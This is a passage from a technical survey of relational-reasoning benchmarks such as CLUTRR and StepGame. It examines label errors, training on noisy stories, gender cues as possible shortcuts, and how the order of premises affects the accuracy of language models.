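The benchmark's first author, Sinha, later acknowledged the problem in *LLMs can sanitize annotations!*, which discusses a story in which Henry is Kathleen's father, Kathleen is Howard's aunt and Howard is Wayne's father. The label lists Henry as Wayne's father, but Henry is Wayne's great-grandfather. A model limited to the original 22 words couldn't have given the right answer, because "great-grandfather" isn't one of them. Sinha's remedy was to have a language model extract the relations from the crowd workers' paraphrases, to find and repair the faulty ones.

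The effect on scores can be large. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* traces most of the errors to the paraphrases and to family graphs that violate common sense. It compares the original benchmark, 400 stories from the corrected generator, CLUTRR 1.3, and CLUTRR-S, a simpler and cleaner variant. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3 with the logic program on each version. For the original benchmark, the table uses the test stories for models trained on clean stories.

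| Version | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68% | 62% | 71% | 59% |
| CLUTRR 1.3 | 97% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| CLUTRR-S | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The original files also differ from one another. The same system scored 83% instead of 62% on the supporting stories that accompany the supporting-noise training set, although that set includes easier stories with k = 2.

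Stronger language models haven't removed the apparent ceiling on the original data. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 1,049 noise-free stories with up to ten facts. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 67% to 73%, depending on the prompt. It scored about 89% on three-step spatial puzzles. Zhang and colleagues found several wrong or incomplete labels, which probably account for part of the shortfall.

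They also let a method give several answers and counted it as correct if any answer matched the label. When GPT-4o extracted the facts, 175 stories yielded two paths between the queried people. Accuracy on these stories was 73% when the system used both paths and 63% when it used only the shorter one. Some of the extra paths come from extraction mistakes and others from the stories themselves, so the ten-point difference does not measure ambiguity alone.

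Only the text models read the story sentences, so errors in those sentences may account for part of the 2019 gap between text and graph models. The errors also help explain how the GAT, a graph model, could score 1.00 on clean stories when a system with exact kinship rules managed only 68% from the text. They can't explain why an LSTM that never saw the sentences fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

DeepProbLog, which combines neural networks with a logic program, avoided such a large drop in accuracy. After training on clean CLUTRR-S stories, it scored 99% on stories with supporting facts, 98% with irrelevant facts and 99% with disconnected ones. CLUTRR-S is an easier test than the original CLUTRR because its language is simpler. Still, the result fits the idea that the other networks failed because of how they combined the facts, since a logic program can derive the answer from the needed facts whatever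 else the story contains.

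## Models trained on noisy stories

If a model fails on noisy stories, training it on such stories could teach it to pick out the facts that connect the two people in the question. A model that learns this should also handle clean stories and do reasonably well on kinds of noise it hasn't seen. But a model could instead learn where the extra facts usually are and skip them, which helps only if the test stories have the same layout. Either model could do well on the kind of noise used in training, so tests on clean stories and unfamiliar noise matter more.

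### Training on one kind of noise

Li and Minervini trained their models separately on stories with supporting, irrelevant and disconnected noise. The table compares the LSTM, which reads a list of triples, with the relational GCN, a graph model. All scores are for k = 3 and for the version of each network with the lowest validation loss.

| Noise in training | Model | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
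|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | LSTM | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Supporting | Relational GCN | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Irrelevant | LSTM | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Irrelevant | Relational GCN | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Disconnected | LSTM | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Disconnected | Relational GCN | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

When tested on the type of noise it was trained on, the LSTM scored between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.00 when it was trained on clean stories. But training on noise reduced its accuracy on clean stories from 1.00 to 0.65, 0.35 or 0.05, depending on the type of noise. Supporting noise caused the largest drop. After training on it, the LSTM scored 0.90 on stories with supporting noise but only 0.05 on clean stories, even though clean stories contain nothing to ignore.

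The simple recurrent network is an even clearer case. After training on stories with disconnected noise, it scored 0.90 on stories with disconnected noise, 0.97 on stories with irrelevant noise and only 0.14 on clean stories. A network that followed the names from one person to the next should do at least as well on the clean stories as on the noisy ones.

For the LSTM, the benefit of training on irrelevant noise carried over almost perfectly to disconnected noise, and vice versa, but neither kind of training helped much with supporting noise. This may be because irrelevant and disconnected facts leave only one route between the two people in the question, while supporting facts add a second.

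Oddly, the LSTM trained on irrelevant noise did better on disconnected noise than on irrelevant noise. The test stories are probably responsible, because the relational GCN shows the same pattern and four different networks scored exactly 0.86 on the test stories with irrelevant noise in every run. A few problems repeated many times, or some wrong labels, would explain this better than chance.

The scores at k = 2 are even less informative, because the bag-of-embeddings model, which ignores order, scored 1.00 on familiar noise after each kind of noise training. At k = 3, it scored only 0.28 to 0.39 on familiar noise.

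Some scores also depend on the rule for choosing the final version of a network. If the experimenter keeps the version with the highest validation accuracy instead, the LSTM trained on supporting noise still does well on that noise (0.93) and badly on clean stories (0.13). But its score on disconnected noise drops from 0.37 to 0.09, and the relational GCN's score on irrelevant noise drops from 0.92 to 0.61. The finding that the LSTM does well on familiar noise and badly on clean stories is therefore more reliable than the exact scores on unfamiliar noise.

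### How noise can teach a new fixed pattern

Suppose that every two-fact training story has one noise fact at the end:

- Donald, father, Michael
- Michael, sister, Dorothy
- Dorothy, son, Paul

The question is what Dorothy is to Donald. A network can answer by composing the first two relations and skipping the third. If three-fact stories also end with one noise fact, they have four facts, so the network can use the length of the list to determine where to stop. It never has to check the names, and its training loss can be as low as that of a network that checks them.

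The same network then gets a clean three-fact story:

- Donald, father, Michael
- Michael, mother, Ruth
- Ruth, daughter, Dorothy

This list is as long as a noisy two-fact story, so the network stops after the second fact and answers "grandmother" instead of "aunt". Noise training has replaced the shortcut of composing every fact with the shortcut of composing every fact except the last.

Real noise can be less regular than this, and accuracy figures don't show which wrong answers the LSTM gave. But the explanation is easy to test, because if it is right, the wrong answers on clean stories should often describe the second-to-last person in the chain.

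Supporting noise has a further weakness as training material because a network doesn't need to ignore it. The extra route leads to the same answer, so training doesn't discourage the network from relying on it. This may be why supporting noise did the most damage to the LSTM's performance on clean stories.

The LSTM's design also makes it hard to select the relevant facts. It encodes the facts without access to the query, so it would have to store all of them in one vector and leave selection to the output layer. The graph models don't separate encoding from selection, which could explain part of their advantage.

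A model that ignores the order of the facts can still do badly when the noise differs between training and testing. The simple GCN, whose answers can't depend on that order, scored only 0.29 on clean stories after training on supporting noise. After training on disconnected noise, it scored 0.01 on supporting noise. Graph models can evidently also learn narrow patterns, which depend on the shape of the graph rather than on positions in a list.

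### Noise training on English stories

Sinha and colleagues ran similar experiments with their text models and the GAT, and only the GAT improved consistently. Training it on the same kind of noise it was tested on, instead of on clean stories, raised its accuracy from 0.24 to 0.98 on supporting noise, from 0.51 to 0.93 on irrelevant noise and from 0.80 to 0.96 on disconnected noise.

Six text models and three kinds of noise give 18 such comparisons for text. Accuracy rose in six and fell in twelve. For example, the BiLSTM with attention fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on supporting noise and from 0.70 to 0.51 on irrelevant noise, but rose from 0.49 to 0.57 on disconnected noise. Many of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs, so they are better evidence that training on noisy stories did not help than that it did harm.

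The results for GSM, the generative-symbolic model, are similar. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* collects figures in which training GSM on matching noise instead of clean stories lowered its accuracy from 66% to 49% on supporting noise and from 77% to 63% on irrelevant noise, but raised it from 36% to 53% on disconnected noise. The clean-trained and noise-trained models were tested on different stories, but harder stories are unlikely to explain GSM's losses. GPT-3 with fixed kinship rules, which doesn't train on the stories, scored higher on the stories used to test the noise-trained models for all three kinds of noise.

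After training on supporting noise, the GAT scored 0.92 on both clean stories and disconnected noise, but only 0.50 on irrelevant noise. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the GAT learns from stories with loops to attend to every path, which works when all the paths lead to the answer but fails when one is a dead end. They found irrelevant noise the most useful for training. After training on it, the GAT scored 0.92 on clean stories, 0.77 on supporting noise and 0.85 on disconnected noise. They argue that the network learns from irrelevant noise to attend only to relevant paths.

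This explanation is plausible, but it rests on accuracy scores rather than on measurements of the network's attention. Li and Minervini's results partly agree with it. After training on supporting noise, their GAT (0.77) and their attention-based graph network (0.56) both did worst on irrelevant noise. The relational GCN did not have this problem.

### Reading difficulty and reasoning difficulty

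A text model can fail because it misreads a sentence or because it combines the facts incorrectly. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the crowd workers' paraphrases with simple template sentences, in the style of an older set of toy reading tasks called bAbI. The noise experiments were otherwise the same. These are the results for the BiLSTM with attention:

| Noise in training | Sentences | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
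|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Paraphrases | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Supporting | Templates | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Irrelevant | Paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Irrelevant | Templates | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Disconnected | Paraphrases | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Disconnected | Templates | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Averaged over all twelve combinations of training and test stories, one BiLSTM's accuracy rose from 0.47 with paraphrases to 0.83 with templates, close to the 0.82 of the GAT, the graph model. The other BiLSTM, the Relation Network and MAC improved about as much, so most of the gap between these text models and the GAT seems to come from difficulty reading the paraphrases. The BERT models still averaged only 0.58 and 0.60.

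Even with easy, templated sentences, the BiLSTM trained on irrelevant noise scored 0.89 on that kind of noise but only 0.63 to 0.66 on all other stories, including clean ones. It seems to have failed to select the relevant facts. This failure is harder to see in the paraphrased stories, where the model scored only 0.51 even on the kind of noise it was trained on.

Sinha and colleagues didn't report a model trained on clean template stories, so we can't tell how much training on noisy stories contributed to the 0.96. Templates also remove the crowd workers' mistakes, so part of the improvement may come from cleaner data rather than easier reading.

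The score of 0.96 on clean stories is also hard to reconcile with the LSTM that scored 0.05 after training on the same kind of noise, since triples are at least as easy to read as template sentences. Attention over the whole story might explain the difference. Reading in both directions doesn't explain it, because Li and Minervini's bidirectional LSTM scored only 0.11.

The way the experimenters label people may also be a cause. Sinha and colleagues drew the placeholders for names at random because a model could use labels assigned in a regular order as markers of position. Li and Minervini print a sample record that numbers Donald, Michael and Dorothy 0, 1 and 2, in chain order. If their networks received such numbers, the networks had an extra cue for learning a fixed pattern. Training both kinds of LSTM on the same stories with random labels would show whether the labelling matters.

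### Shuffled stories and mixed noise

Neither of these CLUTRR experiments combined clean stories with all three kinds of noise in one training set. Such a mixture would make a fixed pattern harder to learn, especially if the facts were also in random order.

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) introduced a benchmark with some of these features, using positions instead of family relations. A story might state that A is left of B and B is above C, and the model has to choose C's position relative to A from eight directions and "overlap". Crowd workers supplied the wording. The generator creates a chain of k facts, shuffles the sentences and picks two entities from the chain at random for the question. A model therefore can't rely on sentence order or assume that the question is about the two ends of the chain.

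By this description, even a story without added noise can contain unneeded facts, because the two entities may be close together on the chain. *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) instead describes the clean set as having exactly k facts for each k-step question.

StepGame's noisy stories mix supporting, irrelevant and disconnected noise in random amounts. In the original experiment, Shi and colleagues trained six models only on clean stories with k from 1 to 5, using 10,000 stories for each length, and tested them on noisy stories with k up to 10. Their own model, TP-MANN, did best. It stores entities and relations in a memory and updates it several times. It scored 86% at k = 1, 31% at k = 5 and 21% at k = 10. The other five scored between 11% and 13% at k = 10, where guessing gives 11%.

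Shuffling the training stories was not enough to make these models reliable on long, noisy ones. But longer chains are hard even without noise, so the scores don't measure the effect of noise alone.

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* describes a noisy version of StepGame with 30,000 training stories for each k from 1 to 10. It lists much higher scores for SynSup, a model first trained on SPARTUN, another synthetic spatial dataset. SynSup scored 99% at k = 1, 70% at k = 5 and 46% at k = 10.

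This improvement cannot be credited to noise training alone, because SynSup was also trained on SPARTUN, while the TP-MANN scores in the same comparison come from Shi and colleagues, who trained it on fewer, shorter and clean stories. A fair test would train the same model once on clean stories and once on an equal number of noisy ones.

SynSup's highest scores are also suspicious, because many StepGame labels are wrong. A manual check of 1,000 stories found 107 with errors. In one, J is to the right of Y, but the label puts Y to the right of J. GPT-3 with a logic program scored 93% at k = 1 and 89% at k = 3, and nearly all of its apparent mistakes in the checked sample were errors in the labels. A model that reasoned correctly would therefore probably score lower than SynSup's 99% and 92%. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* concludes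 that SynSup learned to reproduce the errors.

A more recent paper, *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026), also found that narrow training carries over poorly, although it did not involve noise training. Small language models trained further on single-step questions about directions scored 12.7% to 14.9% on StepGame, compared with 14.2% before. Training on a table of how directions combine raised the score to 18.4%. The paper attributes this gain to familiarity with chained sentences rather than to a better representation of space. Accuracy alone can't confirm that explanation, and 18.4% is still far from reliable reasoning.

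## Evidence that models use gender words

Several text models trained on clean stories did better when the test stories contained extra facts about the family. One proposed reason is that words like "her" in the extra sentences helped the models choose between "aunt" and "uncle". Two papers propose gender cues as an explanation, but neither reports a test that removes such words, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

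### How much gender reveals

Knowing that Dorothy is female halves CLUTRR's 22 possible answers to 11, which is one bit of information out of about 4.5.

In practice, the rules that Sinha and colleagues list can produce only nine gender-neutral relations, because none of them yields a spouse or sibling-in-law relation. Each relation has a male and a female form, so there are 18 possible answers, or nine once the gender is known. If all nine were equally common, a model that used only gender would be right 11% of the time. Gender words alone therefore can't explain scores above 50%.

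But a model can't do well without gender either. If male and female answers are equally common, a model that ignores gender is right at most half the time, even if it works out every relation. The BiLSTM with attention scored 0.58 on clean stories and the GAT scored 1.00, so both almost certainly used gender. Answering the question requires it, so the cue is spurious only if a model uses it instead of working out that Dorothy is the sister of Donald's father.

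The cue doesn't have to be a pronoun. In the triple (Michael, sister, Dorothy), the word "sister" gives Dorothy's gender.

### What the two papers claim

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra facts "may provide some linguistic cues (e.g., about entity genders)" that the text models exploit. They add that the BERT models gained nothing, perhaps because a pretrained language model already captures people's genders.

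The explanation is doubtful for BERT. Placeholders replaced the names, so BERT could have learned a person's gender only from pronouns and relation words, which the other models also saw. Plain BERT scored 0.37 on clean stories, so if it identified gender well, it must have been poor at working out relations. The explanation fits the BERT-LSTM better, because that model had the best clean score of any text model, 0.67, and scored 0.66 with supporting facts.

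Li and Minervini conclude that most models trained on noisy stories may pick up linguistic cues, "i.e. gender", and so predict well on familiar noise at k = 2, while k = 3 remains difficult for some.

The results for different kinds of noise give the first claim some support. Disconnected facts are about other people, so they can't reveal Dorothy's gender, and in the 2019 experiments they didn't noticeably help any text model. Irrelevant facts did help. They are better evidence than supporting facts, which can also restate the relation. For example, "Michael and Dorothy visited their mother, Ruth" repeats that Michael and Dorothy are siblings, which can help a model that misread the first sentence. An irrelevant fact, such as that Dorothy has a son, gives much less information about how she is related to Donald.

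Li and Minervini's rerun of the text models, on three-fact stories, gives less clear evidence. When they kept the versions with the highest validation accuracy, all five text models trained on clean stories scored higher with irrelevant facts than without them, by 3 to 14 points. But three of the five also scored higher with disconnected facts, by 3 to 8 points. Gender can't explain the higher scores with disconnected facts, so part of the gain probably comes from differences between the sets of test stories.

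The extra pronouns can also be wrong. In one of the fifteen sample stories that Sinha and colleagues print, "Kenneth and her mom, Theresa," have a fight, although the record lists Kenneth as male. The same story uses "her" for Ronald, who is Theresa's son. Reusing paraphrases with new names probably causes these errors. The fact (Kenneth, mother, Theresa) fixes only Theresa's gender, so a sentence that a crowd worker wrote about a daughter can be reused with a man's name. Similarly, an added sentence about Dorothy and her son could call Dorothy "he".

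The gender labels may be more reliable than the pronouns. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* reports 16 data errors in the corrected version of CLUTRR and sorts them into four categories, mostly wrong names and faulty family graphs. None of the categories is about gender.

### How much of the gain gender could explain

Suppose that a model gets the relation right with probability r and the gender right with probability g, and that the two are independent. Then

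accuracy = r × g

With supporting facts, the accuracy of the BiLSTM with attention rose from 0.58 to 0.76. If the extra facts improved only g, many combinations fit:

| Relation right (r) | Gender right, clean stories | Gender right, supporting facts | Clean stories with the right relation but wrong gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 18% |
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 27% |
| 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 42% |

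The same rise could also have happened without gender playing any part. If g stayed at 0.90 throughout, r would have to rise from 0.64 to 0.84. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

The model's mistakes could show whether the extra facts help only with gender. If they do, and the two sets of stories are otherwise equally difficult, then r must be at least 0.76, because an answer can be right only if its relation is right. Out of 100 clean stories, at least 18 of the model's 42 mistakes should then have the right relation but the wrong gender, such as "uncle" for "aunt". This is true even if r and g aren't independent. If the mistakes fell evenly on the 21 wrong answers, only two would be of this kind.

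The BiLSTM with averaging rose from 0.53 to 0.76 with irrelevant facts, so at least 23 of its 47 mistakes should be of this kind. Counting them requires only the models' existing answers.

### Why high scores at k = 2 say little

Li and Minervini base their claim about gender on high scores at k = 2. The table shows some of these scores for models trained and tested on the same kind of noise, using the versions with the lowest validation loss.

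| Model | Input | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Triples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bag of embeddings | Triples | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional network | Triples | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| BiLSTM with attention | Text | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| MAC | Text | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Relation Network | Text | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

The models with perfect scores take triples as input, which contain no pronouns. They could still get gender from words like "sister", but knowing the gender leaves nine possible relations, so gender alone can't explain a score of 1.00. The models whose input includes pronouns scored much lower. After training on disconnected noise, the Relation Network scored 0.03 on two-fact stories (k = 2) and 0.50 at k = 3, although the two-fact stories should be easier.

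The bag-of-embeddings model solved every noisy two-fact story even though it can't distinguish "father, then sister" from "sister, then father". Very little variety in the test problems would explain this, as in the clean k = 2 set.

The averages over ten runs again fit individual scores that are multiples of 0.5. For example, the convolutional network's average of 0.60 has a spread of 0.2108, which fits two runs at 1.0 and eight at 0.5. Elsewhere in the k = 2 results, several models average 0.95 with a spread of 0.1581, which fits nine runs at 1.0 and one at 0.5. This suggests that the noisy sets also contain just two equally common problems.

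The test set at k = 2 appears to contain 38 stories, because that number fits the average scores of both the BiLSTM with averaging and the BiLSTM with attention. It also agrees with the *Dataset Card for CLUTRR*, which lists about 445 test stories for each noise dataset. Four sets of roughly 100 three-fact stories would leave about 40 for k = 2. The 38 stories probably tell the same two chains of relations in different words. One attention network that reads triples is an exception to this pattern, because its scores move in steps of 1/38, so the stories may differ in some detail, such as how they number the people.

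This is an inference from averages, and the card doesn't give the number of distinct chains. Anyone with the released files could check the inference, because each record lists the relations in its story.

The training data probably also included both chains. Sinha and colleagues held back some combinations of relations for testing, but only for chains longer than two facts, so that models could learn every basic rule. A model can therefore score 1.00 at k = 2 by memorizing the answer for each pair of relations.

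### A test that would settle the question

The simplest test is to rescore existing answers with gender-neutral labels, so that "uncle" counts as correct when the answer is "aunt". If the extra facts help only with gender, their benefit should disappear.

A second test would vary the gender cue and the extra fact separately. Each of these sentences could go at the end of the opening story:

| Added sentence | Reveals Dorothy's gender | Adds a family fact |
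|---|---|---|
| "Dorothy took her son Paul to the dentist." | Yes | Yes |
| "Dorothy's son Paul went to the dentist." | No | Yes |
| "Dorothy is a woman." | Yes | No |

If gender explains the gain, the first and third sentences should raise accuracy and the second should not. If the second helps as much as the first, the explanation is wrong.

A third test is to swap genders throughout a story and check that "aunt" becomes "uncle" while the relation stays the same. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), which describes a method for swapping genders in classic novels, reports that language models can't be relied on to change only the gendered words, and that they sometimes changed characters' names inconsistently. The method therefore uses mainly fixed rules, which guarantee that nothing else changes.

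Some swaps also affect the rest of the story. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which a male narrator has a pregnant wife. If the narrator becomes a woman with a husband, she must be the one who is pregnant. In another example, changing a daughter into a son must leave the narrator's fiancée and two other sons unchanged. In family stories, changing only one spouse's gender produces a couple that CLUTRR's rules don't allow. Swapping everyone's gender avoids this.

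The effects of names and pronouns also need to be tested separately. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) first changed both in descriptions of people, then changed only the pronouns of someone with the gender-neutral name Alex Wilson. Changing both barely affected the average rating from 14 language models (4.22 before and 4.21 after), but the models were making social judgements rather than inferences. For CLUTRR models that see placeholders instead of names, only the pronouns and relation words need changing.

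### The puzzle of Alice's sisters

The closest test to "Dorothy is a woman" uses a different family puzzle. In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told language models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has six sisters, her brother has seven, because Alice is also his sister. The puzzle has four versions that differ only in the numbers, and each model attempted every version at least 30 times with each of several prompts.

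Most models were right less than 20% of the time, but GPT-4o averaged 65% and Claude 3 Opus 43%. On the versions that were hard for models, the most common wrong answer was the number of sisters Alice has, which leaves out Alice herself.

The models may make this mistake because they miss that Alice is female, which the original puzzle shows only through the word "she". Nezhurina and colleagues tested this by keeping the same family and asking how many girls there are in total. The answer is again the number of sisters plus one, and it also depends on Alice being a girl. Most models got this right nearly every time, including some that almost never solved the original. So they could infer Alice's gender but failed to use it when counting her brother's sisters.

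Adding the sentence "Alice is female" nevertheless raised average accuracy, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B improved on all four versions. This is the most direct evidence that stating a gender redundantly can help a model answer a question about family relations, and it makes the proposed explanation of the CLUTRR results more plausible. But the sentence also mentions Alice again, which may have reminded the models to count her. Adding "Alice is tall" instead would show whether the improvement comes from stating her gender or only from the reminder.

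Gender explains little of the models' unreliability on this puzzle. All four versions use the same gender words, yet GPT-4's accuracy ranged from close to 0% on one to close to 100% on another. Accuracy still differed between versions after the extra sentence was added. GPT-4o, for example, was nearly always right on two and much worse on the other two.

A variant with two named siblings supports the same conclusion. It begins by stating that Alice and Bob are sister and brother, so the models didn't have to work out anyone's gender from a pronoun. The models' accuracy still changed sharply with the numbers in the problem, and Claude 3 Opus did much worse than on the original version.

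These results are for models from 2024 and earlier. The strongest model in the study, o1-preview, was right nearly every time on most versions of the family puzzle, so current models may not fail in the same way.

### Swapping names

Other tests change the gender of names where it shouldn't affect the reasoning. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gave language models logic problems about what is probable, using men's names, women's names or the letters X and Y. Accuracy with men's and women's names differed by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.3 at most. By comparison, asking about one half of an "and" statement instead of the other changed accuracy by about 5 points on average. The gender of a name therefore seems to matter very little in abstract logic problems, though gender gives models no clue to the answer in these problems.

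Video models gave a very different result. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) replaced one character's name with another's in questions about a television comedy to see whether the answer changed. All three models changed their answers more often when the new character had a different gender, by 13 to 28 percentage points. Replacing Sheldon with Howard, another man, never changed the answer, while replacing Penny with Leonard always did. The paper concludes that the models use gender as a rough filter and can't reliably tell apart characters of the same gender. This use of gender is clearly spurious, because the models relied on it instead of identifying the person. However, the test concerns recognising people in a video rather than working out how they are related.

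### Gender and extra facts in language models

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 models to extract facts from CLUTRR stories, and they list wrong genders among the common errors, along with missing relations and wrong people. Getting the gender of the second person in the query wrong is enough to change a correct "aunt" to "uncle".

Extra facts do not seem to help most of these models. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) compared answers based on all the facts in a CLUTRR story with answers based on a compact selection of them. On 2,307 questions with an unambiguous answer, six language models were 3.2 to 6.1 points more accurate with the selection, while a seventh, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, was 0.6 points less accurate.

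This is the opposite of the 2019 result for text models. It fits the suggestion that a model which already recognises gender gains nothing from more cues, but the extra facts may also have distracted the models, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The exception was EXAONE, which was 7.6 points less accurate with the selection than with the whole story on the 330 simplest questions, all with two-fact chains. If it was using the extra facts to identify gender, many of the additional mistakes should have the right relation but the wrong gender.

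## Reordering tests on large language models

Researchers have tested large language models by giving them the same problem with its facts in a different order, mostly using logic puzzles, arithmetic problems and graphs rather than family stories. None of the CLUTRR experiments described so far ran this test on a trained model. Models from 2022 to 2024 often lost 10 to 30 percentage points of accuracy when the facts were no longer in the order the solution uses them. Newer models that reason at length before answering seem much less sensitive to order, but there is less evidence on them.

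### If-then rules in five orders

The best-known test is from *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024). They adapted the kind of logic puzzle that Zhang and colleagues had used to train BERT, with invented words in the rules ("If fum, then wozz"). The conclusion, such as "Alice is wozz", always follows, and an answer counts as correct only if the model writes out a completely valid proof, so a model gets no credit for guessing.

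The proofs need between 4 and 12 rules. Chen and colleagues generated 200 problems for each proof length and wrote each problem in 15 versions, combining five rule orders with 0, 5 or 10 distractors (unneeded rules). This gives 9 × 200 × 15 = 27,000 problems.

The five orders differ in how closely they follow the proof. Chen and colleagues graded them with Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every pair of rules:

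τ = (pairs in proof order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

Suppose a proof uses rules 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. Four rules form six pairs.

| Order in the prompt | Pairs in proof order | Pairs in reverse order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 6 | −1 |

Two orders with the same τ can still differ in difficulty. If each rule depends on the one numbered just before it, a reader who goes from top to bottom and uses each rule as soon as possible needs two passes through "4, 1, 2, 3" but three through "1, 4, 3, 2".

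Chen and colleagues used orders with τ of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. These are the shares of valid proofs for problems with 12 needed rules and no distractors:

| τ | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5-turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proof order) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
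| −1 (reverse order) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best in proof order, by margins far too large to be due to chance. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved away from the proof, but GPT-4-turbo did worst at τ = 0.5, the closest of the other orders to the proof.

Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4-turbo generally did better with reversed rules than with shuffled ones. Their explanation is that a reversed list suits backward chaining, in which the model starts from the conclusion and looks for a rule that would prove it. This explanation is plausible, but the 12-rule results give it little support. When the rules are not in proof order, each of GPT-4-turbo's scores has a margin of error of about five points, and its 84.0% with reversed rules is within that margin of two of its three scores with shuffled rules.

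### Inventing a missing step

The wrong proofs suggest why order matters. Suppose the next rule on the list is "If fum, then wozz", but nothing has yet shown that Alice is fum. The model should skip the rule and return to it later, but models often asserted that Alice is fum and carried on. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to use the rules in the order they appear.

For PaLM 2-L, the share of answers with an invented statement rose from 8.5% in proof order to 30.0% in reverse order, which accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. For GPT-4-turbo, it rose from 1.5% to 12.5%. The network that merges family relations in reading order makes a similar mistake, but here the mistake is visible in the written proof.

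The explanation fits GPT-3.5-turbo less well. When the rules were shuffled, its share of invented statements stayed at roughly a third, but the share of answers wrongly stating that the conclusion couldn't be proved rose from 24.5% to between 50% and 55%.

Distractors lowered accuracy further. Chen and colleagues conclude that they also magnify the effect of order, but that depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or relative to accuracy in proof order. With ten distractors, PaLM 2-L proved 36.5% of the 12-rule conclusions in proof order and 17.0% in reverse order. This gap of 19.5 points is smaller than the 30.5 points without distractors, but reversing the rules reduced the number of correct proofs by more than half, compared with about a third without distractors.

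To check whether the position of the needed rules could explain the results, Chen and colleagues put those rules together in one block at the start, middle or end of the list. Moving the block changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points, so the order of the rules within it mattered much more than its position.

Saparov and He (2022) had already found a similar effect in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. They gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, eight worked examples and then a question about categories of invented creatures, such as the "wumpus". The input either followed the order of the proof or reversed it. The difference in accuracy between the two orders grew with the length of the proof, and accuracy on five-step proofs in reverse order fell to chance.

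InstructGPT made a different kind of mistake. Its wrong proofs usually first went wrong at a step that was valid but led away from the conclusion, and the model then failed to return to the correct proof. The mistakes probably differed because Saparov and He's puzzles contained unneeded statements that the model could follow, whereas the 12-rule problems in the table above contained only rules that the proof needed.

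InstructGPT also did much better when the categories were real and the statements true, as in "Cats are carnivores", and its accuracy did not fall between three and five steps. Saparov and He suggest that it used background knowledge to skip steps. Tests with invented words may therefore exaggerate how much order matters in ordinary text, including family stories, where a model has already learned that a father's sister is an aunt.

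### Reordered arithmetic problems

Chen and colleagues also built R-GSM, a set of 220 reordered problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic. They chose problems with at least five sentences, left the question at the end and reordered the other sentences by hand, making small edits for grammar. They checked that each problem's answer stayed the same.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills just before the question. A model that follows the order of the sentences subtracts ten $5 bills at the end and answers 290. All four models solved the original and failed the reordered version.

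| Model | Original | Reordered | Share of solved originals that the model then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 10.1% |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 35.1% |

The percentages imply that GPT-3.5-turbo failed 52 problems it had previously solved and solved 18 it had previously failed. Nearly a third of its results changed, though its accuracy fell by only 15.5 points.

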